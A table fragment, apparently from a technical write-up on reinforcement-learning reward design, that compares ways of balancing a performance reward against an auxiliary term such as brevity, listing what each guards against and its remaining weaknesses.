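| Weight tied to the group's error rate | Saturation | On hard prompts, the longest right answer may get no reinforcement |
| Gate on correctness | An easier term, or scarce success | Full pressure from A returns in all-right groups |
| ACOER's controller | Falls in average accuracy | Slow declines and losses on hard problems can escape it |
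| Dropping A near the ceiling of P | Saturation | A badly set threshold can reward worse performance |
| Floor under P | Loss of measured performance | P may sink to the floor, and unmeasured qualities have no protection |
| Target for A | Growth of A beyond a useful level | A poor target can force a loss of performance |
| Priority order with a tolerance | Trading performance for A | A still decides among near-ties, for better or worse |
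| Potential-based shaping | Training aids that distort the final policy | It can't express lasting aims such as brevity |
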